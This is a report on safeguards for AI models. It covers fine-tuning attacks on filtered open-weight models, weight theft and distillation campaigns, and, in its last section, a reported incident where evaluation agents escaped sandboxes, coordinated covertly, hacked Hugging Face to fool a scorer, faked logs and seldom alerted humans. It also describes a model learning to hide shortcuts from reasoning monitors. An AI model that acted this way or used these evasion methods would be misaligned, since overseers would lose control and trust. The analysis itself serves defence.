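Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the field. Inventors of defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last for several hundred steps, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency. Most of the defences in *TamperBench* failed, which fits this pattern.

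### Keeping the knowledge out

The most promising results come from starting earlier. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch on data from which they had removed documents about hazardous biology. Their filter has two stages:

1. A keyword search passes any document that contains fewer than two terms from a blocklist. Another AI model had drawn up the list from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass at this stage.
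2. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, reads the rest. It removes those that look hazardous and returns ordinary biology to the training data.

The keyword search takes little computation and leaves the classifier only about one document in twelve to read. It used 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors.

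The strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search caught. It took out 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase, and many of them were harmless. The researchers still found no loss on tests of common sense, reading, or knowledge outside biology. They caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't measure.

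They then attacked the 6.9-billion-parameter models by training them on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack for all 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as the best defences applied after training. Fine-tuning them on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, although it had done so with TAR. The same fine-tuning quickly defeated a rival method that scrambles activations.

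This is much better evidence than exists for unlearning or TAR, though O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge its limits. Their models were weak for their size and had not been trained as chatbots, and the researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which are easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

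The barrier is also small in absolute terms. The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost under $140 if each rented for $4 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data would be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. But that sum covers writing expert test questions as well as collecting text, and it includes chemistry and cybersecurity. Someone who needed only a large collection of published papers might pay far less. Data for a real weapon could be much harder to find than data for this fairly harmless stand-in, but nobody has measured how much harder.

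### Does not knowing make a model slow to learn?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the usual explanation of these results in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They prove that even if a model contains no information about the harmful data, that alone cannot guarantee that an attacker will need at least *B* updates.

This is because different sets of weights can give identical replies and contain the same information, yet learn at different speeds. A guarantee based only on the information must hold for all of these sets, so *B* can't exceed the number of updates the fastest one needs. Rosati and colleagues also construct an artificial model that contains no information about the task but learns it in a single update.

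They then tried this on the models from *Deep Ignorance*, in a short test of 293 updates. On the biology questions used in the attack, the unfiltered model reached 68.9% and the filtered one 58.5%. After a change to the filtered model's weights that took little compute and left its behaviour the same, it reached 69.3%. On new questions, its gap to the unfiltered model shrank from about 15 points to 6. They could also slow the unfiltered model's learning until it looked more resistant than the filtered one, so a developer could pass a careless tamper test without removing anything.

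Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance. That claim is stronger than their experiment supports. The experiment was about a thirtieth as long as the original attack, covered three runs, and used a plain training method that fits their theory neatly but is simpler than the ones attackers usually use. Some of the improvement may also have come from the model learning how to take the test. But their proof still holds, and it means that a developer has to measure how quickly a filtered model relearns, using several kinds of attack, instead of inferring it from what the filter removed.

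### Finer filters, and active suppression

Dropping a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph also discards the harmless text around it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as a neighbouring subject to keep. In the stronger version of their method, the model sees a blank in place of each medical token and never learns to predict that token. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than removing documents did.

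The effect grew with the size of the model. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. These figures describe how little the models had learned, and teaching them afterwards takes much less effort. An attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the token-filtered model as to restore one treated with RMU. As the models grew, the text needed for an attack became a smaller share of their original training text.

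A model trained on filtered data can still learn to refuse questions about the filtered subject. After refusal training, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, while continuing to answer other questions. To do this, it apparently only had to distinguish unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further and used some of the removed documents as a negative example. For most of training, the model learns from the filtered data as usual. After every 50 steps, it takes one step on the most medical documents in the opposite direction, so that it gets worse at predicting them. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

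ordinary step: *θ* ← *θ* − *η* ∇*L*(kept text)

suppression step: *θ* ← *θ* + *c* *η* ∇*L*(medical text)

where *L* is the prediction error, ∇*L* is the direction in which it rises fastest, *η* is the size of an ordinary step, and *c* makes the suppression step larger.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical text an attacker needed before each model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

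| Protection | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

After suppression, restoring the largest model's lost skill took about 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone, and suppression did little damage to general ability. Yet the 2.09 million tokens needed amount to only about 300 scientific papers, at 7,000 tokens each. The measure may exaggerate how fast real skill returns. At the end of a much longer attack, the suppressed model still did worse on medical exam questions than the document-filtered model, although by then it did no worse than the token-filtered one.

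The table also seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering withstood training on 305 million tokens. Most of the difference probably comes from what each study counted as recovery. A model can learn the vocabulary and style of medical writing, and so predict it well, long before it can answer precise questions. A claim that a model resists a given number of tokens therefore means little unless the developer says which ability was tested.

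Adding a second protection to filtering doesn't always help. O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on documents about hazardous biology that another AI model had rewritten to contain errors. At best, the models relearned the hazardous material slightly more slowly, and in many cases their scores on the hazardous questions went up. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

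### Where filtering fails

A model trained without certain facts can still use them when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave each model a passage containing the answer, and the models trained on filtered data did well. Combining filtering with a method that scrambles activations prevented this, but no defense they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. A downloaded agent with a search tool could therefore look up much of what its developer removed from the training data.

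How much this matters is unclear. The questions were designed so that a non-expert could answer them easily with the passage, so a good score shows that the model can read the passage, which a person with the same search tool could also do. Real projects require someone to know what to search for and which of two conflicting papers to trust. Human experts are better at this than novices, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test on large models.

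Filtering also works poorly for abilities that serve both attack and defence. A developer can drop virology papers from the training data and still have a good coding assistant, but it can't drop everything that helps a model find security flaws, because much of it is ordinary knowledge of how programs work. Later training can also add such skills, as it did with GLM-5.3. Rathi and Radford suggest that the vendor of a closed model could offer the public a filtered version and give vetted users a full one. A developer of open models could similarly publish only the filtered weights, but this would withhold abilities that many defenders want.

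Wallace and colleagues found that roughly halving some of the biological material in gpt-oss's training data made little difference, which is discouraging for filtering. Casper and colleagues infer from this that filtering depends on how a developer carries it out. That is plausible, because the model could still learn from the material that remained. Rathi and Radford also found that even a small rise in labelling errors made a good filter much less effective. But size could also explain the result, since gpt-oss is far larger than any model on which filtering has worked. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. Both explanations remain open until somebody thoroughly filters the training data of a model that size and publishes the results.

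When the labels for dangerous training data are imperfect, developers can let the model learn the material in a part of the network from which they can remove it. *Beyond Data Filtering* develops one such method, which steers chosen knowledge into particular parameters during training. Related methods still worked when only half of the harmful examples were labeled.

None of this affects a model's goals. A model that can't answer virology questions can still delete a customer's files or falsely report that it ran a test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because few documents contain them, whereas a tendency such as toxicity can arise without any particular knowledge. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic and harmful text sometimes produced models that were easier to jailbreak. Rathi and Radford expect that developers could influence a model's character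 by filtering out text such as stories about AI systems that turn on people, but they did not test this.

### What a developer can claim

Qi and colleagues draw a comparison with safe ratings. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can use the rating to decide whether that is long enough for the police to arrive, even though someone may still be able to open the safe.

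A developer of open weights can make the same kind of claim. It might say that experienced engineers trained the model on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, using 34 processor-hours and several standard methods, and that the best of their 50 attempts failed to restore a stated level of performance on a stated test. Each part of the claim tells a reader something about who could get further:

- **Data.** Collecting the right material may be the largest cost, especially where the important details are unpublished. It is small where a few hundred public papers are enough.
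- **Compute.** At the scale of these experiments, this is the weakest barrier. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.
- **Skill.** The reruns of TAR and the dispute over *Deep Ignorance* both suggest that a better choice of attack can remove much of the apparent protection, so the developer should say how hard its testers tried and how much they knew about the defence.

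The developer should also report what the model can do when a user supplies the missing documents and how the protection affected the model's performance on ordinary tasks, because readers can't infer any of this from the label "tamper-resistant" alone.

On current evidence, careful filtering of a model's training data is a real obstacle to someone who has a laptop, a published method for removing refusals and no scientific training. It would only delay a funded team that has the relevant scientific papers, and that team could then share its altered copy of the model.

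## Leaked, stolen and copied weights

Every argument for a closed API assumes that nobody outside the developer's control has a usable copy of the model. The developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and "can see who is using it for what", as Hadley (2026) notes in *Guardrails Under Test*. The developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone has taken.

Stealing a closed model's weights gives the thief the same access as an open release, but of a model that nobody prepared for release. Its developer had less reason to filter the training data thoroughly or to test what a hostile team could train the model to do. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so anyone who stole the weights behind the public product would also have the model that Anthropic reserves for approved organisations.

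Vendors' safety claims now depend on preventing theft. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. To prevent this, the companies must keep extremists from misusing the API or getting the weights.

### Three leaks

In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-written stories and anime-style pictures. Its image model was soon circulating on file-sharing networks. Hobbyists retrained it and blended it with other models, so parts of it ended up in models with other names. Casper and colleagues note that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, though they don't link this to NovelAI.

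Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in March 2023, about a week after the company began giving the weights to approved researchers. Somebody posted a download link on a public forum, and within days hobbyists were running the model on laptops. Meta asked websites to remove copies but couldn't recall the ones people already had. Meta openly released the next version, Llama 2, that July.

The leak shows how weak vetting becomes when many people hold a copy. If 1,000 approved users each have a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is

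1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a strong model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had made it by retraining Llama 2.

None of these models could have helped much with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack, so their modest consequences are weak evidence of what would follow the theft of a leading 2026 model.

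No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its model weights in 2025 or 2026. The closest reported case is from April 2026, when an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The group reportedly got access to the model, which is much less serious than getting its weights, because Anthropic could still cut off that access.

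The lack of confirmed thefts is only slightly reassuring. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, notes that most intrusions by state-backed groups and similarly persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels based on the attackers each should stop.

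| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary access controls, and encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, with copies monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
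| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A network with no outside connection, except where the model serves users |

A model that ships on phones can't reach the upper levels, because its users already have the file. On a server, a large model's size helps the defender because the weights take longer to copy out. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second. That is enough for roughly 250,000 tokens of text a second, but copying the weights would take more than 11 days, even if the thief used the full bandwidth. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

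The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some believed the measures for SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found measures to protect weights in 11 companies' policies. Companies generally don't publish their own position on RAND's scale, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on SL4. If these estimates are right,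 a leading vendor has a reasonable chance of stopping a criminal gang but should not expect to stop a determined intelligence service.

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed a training delay that was meant partly to improve protection for its weights. Dario Amodei wrote that the company's security had been below the standard it wanted for its next generation of models, though no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

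### Expected harm from theft

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that people seriously misuse a model 10 times a year while it stays behind an API, and would do so 1,000 times a year if anyone could download it. The chance of theft is 5% a year, and the thief publishes the weights immediately. The expected number of serious misuses in a year is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5.

Theft accounts for 50 of these misuses, or 84%. Reducing the chance of theft from 5% to 4% would prevent an average of 9.9 misuses a year, slightly more than the 9.5 prevented by a perfect filter that stopped all misuse through the API.

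The vendor would see about 10 misuses in most years and about 1,000 in a year when the weights were out, so the average of 59.5 doesn't describe any actual year. Several quiet years on the API therefore provide hardly any evidence about the larger part of the risk, which comes from the weights getting out.

Over three years, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

Weights stolen in the first year remain available in the second and third. The chance that the weights have been stolen is therefore 5% in the first year, 9.75% in the second and about 14.3% in the third. The expected total is about 317 misuses, compared with 179 if the chance stayed at 5% each year.

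The example probably overstates how often a theft would lead to widespread misuse, because a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it to itself. If only one theft in five led to publication, and the others caused no additional misuse, the yearly figure would fall to

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.9.

But a hostile government could do great damage with a private copy, so counting those thefts as harmless is too generous.

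The three-year total is also too high if developers soon publish equally capable models, because much of the later misuse would happen anyway. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, many of which have open weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training its own model on a large number of the original's answers, a method called distillation. Developers often use distillation legitimately, for example to make a smaller version of their own model.

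Distillation without the vendor's permission is a partial leak. The copier gets only abilities that show in the original model's answers, and may end up with a weaker model. But the vendor can't filter, monitor or withdraw the new model, and if the copier publishes it, anyone can use those abilities.

Account monitoring has trouble catching this because a campaign can be spread over many accounts. Briefly's *Why AI Companies Are Suddenly Worried About Theft* quotes Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary paying customer could easily reach over a few months. RAND's suggested limit on each account's usage wouldn't help much against someone with thousands of accounts.

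In April 2026, a White House memo accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of running such campaigns on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made more specific accusations in a joint advisory on distillation campaigns. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

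The companies allegedly hid their activity by using cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. When a vendor blocked one route, their software switched automatically to another.

Two problems make the agencies' lists of distilled models harder to rely on as a record of what each company took and when, though they don't refute the main accusation. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released it at the end of September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had already published for anyone to use.

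The agencies recommend that vendors look for accounts that start at maximum usage and subscriptions that are used far more than normal. They also recommend that vendors share information, since each sees only part of a campaign, and that they subtly alter the answers sent to suspected copiers to make the data less valuable. Altering answers carries a risk that blocking doesn't, because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. This could do real damage if the customer were a hospital or a software company.

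Lawfare doubts that the government can easily stop the practice, because the campaigns grew out of a larger grey market that sells customers in mainland China access to American AI services, and closing one group of accounts leaves that market in place.

There is little public evidence on whether a copy inherits the original's safety training. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that distillation can strip away guardrails meant to keep answers politically neutral and truthful, but this was an official's claim about those particular guardrails, not a test result.

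A copy trained on a model's answers will probably inherit its refusals only if the copier wants it to. Someone who asks only coding and maths questions will collect very few refusals, and can delete those before training. A vendor's filter on dangerous biology may do more to keep the copy safe, since the copier can't train on blocked answers. The filter won't stop the copy from learning general skills, and someone who has copied a model's programming ability can train the copy further for hacking.

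GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks that SaferAI gave it. If Z.AI trained it on answers from American models, this suggests that those models' refusals did not carry over in any useful way. But Z.AI also does its own post-training, which could have weakened any refusals the model had learned. To tell whether refusals failed to carry over or were weakened later, researchers would have to distil the same model into several fresh ones and vary only how many refusals they left in the data.

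### Tracing copies after release

Once weights are public, their developer can sometimes recognise a copy by its fingerprint, a set of features that identify the model it came from. If the developer can get the suspect file, it can compare the weights directly, since light fine-tuning leaves most of them close to their original values. If it can only send the model questions, it can ask secret ones that it trained the original to answer in unusual ways. If an unrelated model had a one-in-1,000 chance of matching each answer, the chance of three independent matches would be one in a billion.

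A vendor that gives weights to several customers can put a different mark in each copy, so that a leaked copy identifies the customer it came from. Mensch said that the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark. But if the mark is a set of secret replies, heavy retraining may remove it, and a distilled model has entirely different weights. Someone who runs a stolen model privately may never give the vendor a chance to test it.

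Even a reliable fingerprint only identifies a copy, and someone still has to act on that. Casper and colleagues point out that open models are often modified and redistributed many times in different countries, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible for a harmful version.

The platforms that host models are the most obvious place to remove copies. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, Transformer, November 2026). Many were made with abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) gives an earlier count of over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

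These counts show how many altered versions are available, but the same original model can appear many times, and the tags don't show how well the alterations worked or what people do with the altered models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that such changes merely turn a model into "an answering machine".

Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for that. In early October, the platform removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed for offensive hacking. It left up a similar version by the same creator, available to users who accepted certain conditions, as well as other creators' models for offensive hacking. Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated them differently.

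Enforcement is important because of what these models can do. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 turned known browser flaws into working attacks in 12% of test attempts. In a separate test, a copy without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

When a popular platform takes down a copy of a model whose refusals have been removed, people without technical skills have a harder time finding it. The takedown has little effect on a capable group, which can remove the refusals itself because current trained-in safeguards rarely withstand much tampering. Peer-to-peer networks, which helped spread LLaMA, are harder to police because no single company holds the files.

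Companies that rent out computers offer another chance to intervene, at least for large models. Few criminals own the hardware needed to run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so many would have to rent it. The provider could verify the customer's identity, keep payment records and respond to a court order.

Recognising the model itself would be harder. A provider could compare files with a list of known stolen ones, but changing a single number in the weights would defeat an exact match. A more tolerant comparison would require inspecting what customers store or run. Many hospitals and banks would not accept this, and it would be impossible if the customer encrypts the data and the provider can't read the machine's memory. A thief could also rent from a provider that does few checks on its customers, or use no provider if the model is small enough to run on a laptop.

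## When the model itself misbehaves

An AI company's own agents already run on its computers, often with the usual filters off and with tools for writing and running code, whereas a thief has to break in to reach the model. If one of these agents acts against the developer's wishes, the developer has no customer to investigate or ban, and the harm can begin long before a release.

Monitoring is also harder to rely on here because agents can act faster than people can review their work, and because a model may learn to avoid whatever triggers the monitor or interfere with the monitor itself. AI companies reported examples of all these problems in 2026.

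### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to use one known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text, called the flag. The agents worked in sandboxes (sealed-off virtual computers) with no direct access to the internet or to each other, but they all installed software through one shared service.

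METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents turned that service into a message board. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

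According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

OpenAI first said that the agents had been trying to steal the test's solutions. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained it. METR had an AI model sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it found that 97 were interested in the scorer, though METR did not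 check these labels closely. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the ones they already had.

METR's explanation is more convincing because it is based on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. It also matters for prevention, since better securing the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them.

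The trouble seems to have started with impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were allowed to reason more were also more likely to end up on the board.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined in. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's scan found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. Giving agents an obvious way to report a problem would take little work, though nobody knows how many of these agents would have used it.

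### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other notes and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw some of this, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know its significance |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the shared service | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the run could continue |
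| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the break-in, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| July 8–13 | Set up a new board, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| July 19 | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |

OpenAI's security tools worked better than this outcome suggests. Two weeks before the attack, they led staff to the right evaluation, and the staff could see that agents were using the service as a message board. But OpenAI had no rule requiring staff to stop the run after such a finding. The company accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signals.

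The sandbox failed because the agents found previously unknown flaws in the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it on July 6, and agents were using it to reach the internet again within two days.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It cut the agents off on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The alert on July 19 concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI connected the two events on July 20, when it found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after July 13, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn that the attackers were its models.

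### The safeguards that were off

Tests of hacking ability have to run without the usual filters, which makes them one of the riskiest uses of a strong model. But a monitor that only reads what the agents do and raises alerts doesn't lower their scores, so measuring ability is no reason to leave it off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company already had such monitors on many training runs and on most use of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

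OpenAI makes three claims about what its other safeguards would have done:

- With the instructions and software that surround the model in its products, the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold.
- Its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs it tested.
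- Its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

These claims are plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own systems after the event, and it calls the first two results preliminary. During the investigation it also tuned its monitors to detect the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, so their success on this incident is weaker evidence that they would catch the next one. METR couldn't check the claims, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

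The number of agents also made this an easy case for a monitor. Suppose that a monitor notices only 1% of the runs in which an agent misbehaves. With 1,200 such runs, the chance that it notices at least one is

1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁰ > 99.99%.

A monitor with a 1% chance of catching any one misbehaving agent is more likely to catch at least one when many misbehave. Calculating that chance as if the agents were independent gives too optimistic a figure, since copies of the same model reason alike and a monitor that misses one may miss them all. Still, a monitor that would certainly catch an incident involving many agents could be nearly useless against one agent working quietly.

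An alert also has to lead to action quickly. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, and it is building systems to stop evaluations when nobody responds. Pausing for a false alarm wastes some computing time, which is much easier to accept than cutting off an innocent customer. Half an hour would have been fast enough for an attack that took days to develop, but it is too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database, which can take seconds.

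### What a monitor can learn from written reasoning

Leading models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, as they work through a task. A monitor, usually another model, can read this reasoning alongside the agent's actions. It can reveal the purpose of an action that looks innocent. For example, downloading a dataset is routine, but the reasoning might show that the agent downloaded it to find out how to fool a scorer.

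OpenAI says that models' reasoning is generally easy to monitor today, but that this may not last. Some researchers used to be more sceptical, arguing that the written reasoning often differs from whatever produces the answer. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) give their impression that their team at Google DeepMind helped shift the field away from that view.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were very open in their reasoning, even while they tried to falsify other records. They developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and METR found such fakes in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All were small, obvious tests, meant to help fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with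 METR's finding, although METR adds that the agents' preparations for the fakes were still visible in the transcripts.

Yet the agents did not disguise their reasoning, where they discussed the cheating openly. METR isn't sure why. One possibility it suggests is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on this reasoning, so the agents may have learned that scorers don't look at it.

The model that reviews the evidence can also be a weak point. METR had far too much text for three people to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies, but isn't confident it would have caught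 them. A company that monitors a model with a copy of that model faces the same problem. Using a different model or having people check a sample would be safer.

### Google's training accident

Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but in one training run accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

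A model can avoid a penalty like this by no longer taking shortcuts, or by taking them without writing about them. If shortcuts still earn a good score on the task, training may favour the second, because the model gets the reward without the penalty.

After the accident, shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement in behaviour and missed that much of the change was in what the model disclosed.

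This was one training run at one company, and other penalties may have larger or smaller effects. But it shows that a monitor can get worse even if nobody changes it. The developer's training had changed what the model wrote in its reasoning, and therefore what the monitor could detect. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

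The monitor sits outside the weights, but its usefulness depends on a habit that training puts into them. A developer that wants to keep the monitor therefore has to protect that habit:

- It should score the model on what it does and leave the reasoning out of the score.
- When a monitor finds cheating, it should first repair the task that made cheating pay. Punishing the model for the passage that gave it away could teach it to omit such passages.
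- It should check a sample of actions without using the reasoning. Otherwise it can't estimate how much misbehaviour goes unmentioned, which is how a change like Google's would show up.

OpenAI faces this problem in its own fixes. It is expanding the use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. Grading the agent's actions should discourage cheating, but grading its reasoning could create much the same incentive as Google's accident.

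The same applies to anyone who trains the model later. A company that downloads open weights and fine-tunes them on its own tasks could unknowingly make the model's reasoning less informative, then rely on a monitor that worked well on the original model.

A model can also interfere with a monitor more directly. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage monitoring in tests that Google built to tempt it. This is encouraging, although a model may recognise a test. Keeping the monitor's settings and records on systems that the agents can't reach is a more dependable precaution than testing.

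### Models that never leave the company

Tests before release came too late for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it and the harm happened during a test. Some of the misbehaviour had begun earlier, in training. On May 12, an agent couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. Two weeks later, agents had found a way onto the internet.

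An AI company's experimental model may be stronger than anything the company sells, and researchers may run thousands of copies before anyone has finished studying it. Its access to the company's systems gives it opportunities to misbehave that a customer's copy would not have.

It took OpenAI some time to switch off a model inside the company. After the alert on July 19, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. By July 23, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using that family of models. It then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29.

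Shutting down a model also does not remove the keys and code its agents left behind, which other agents can then use. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code from the earlier attack in the shared service and used them to regain administrator access.

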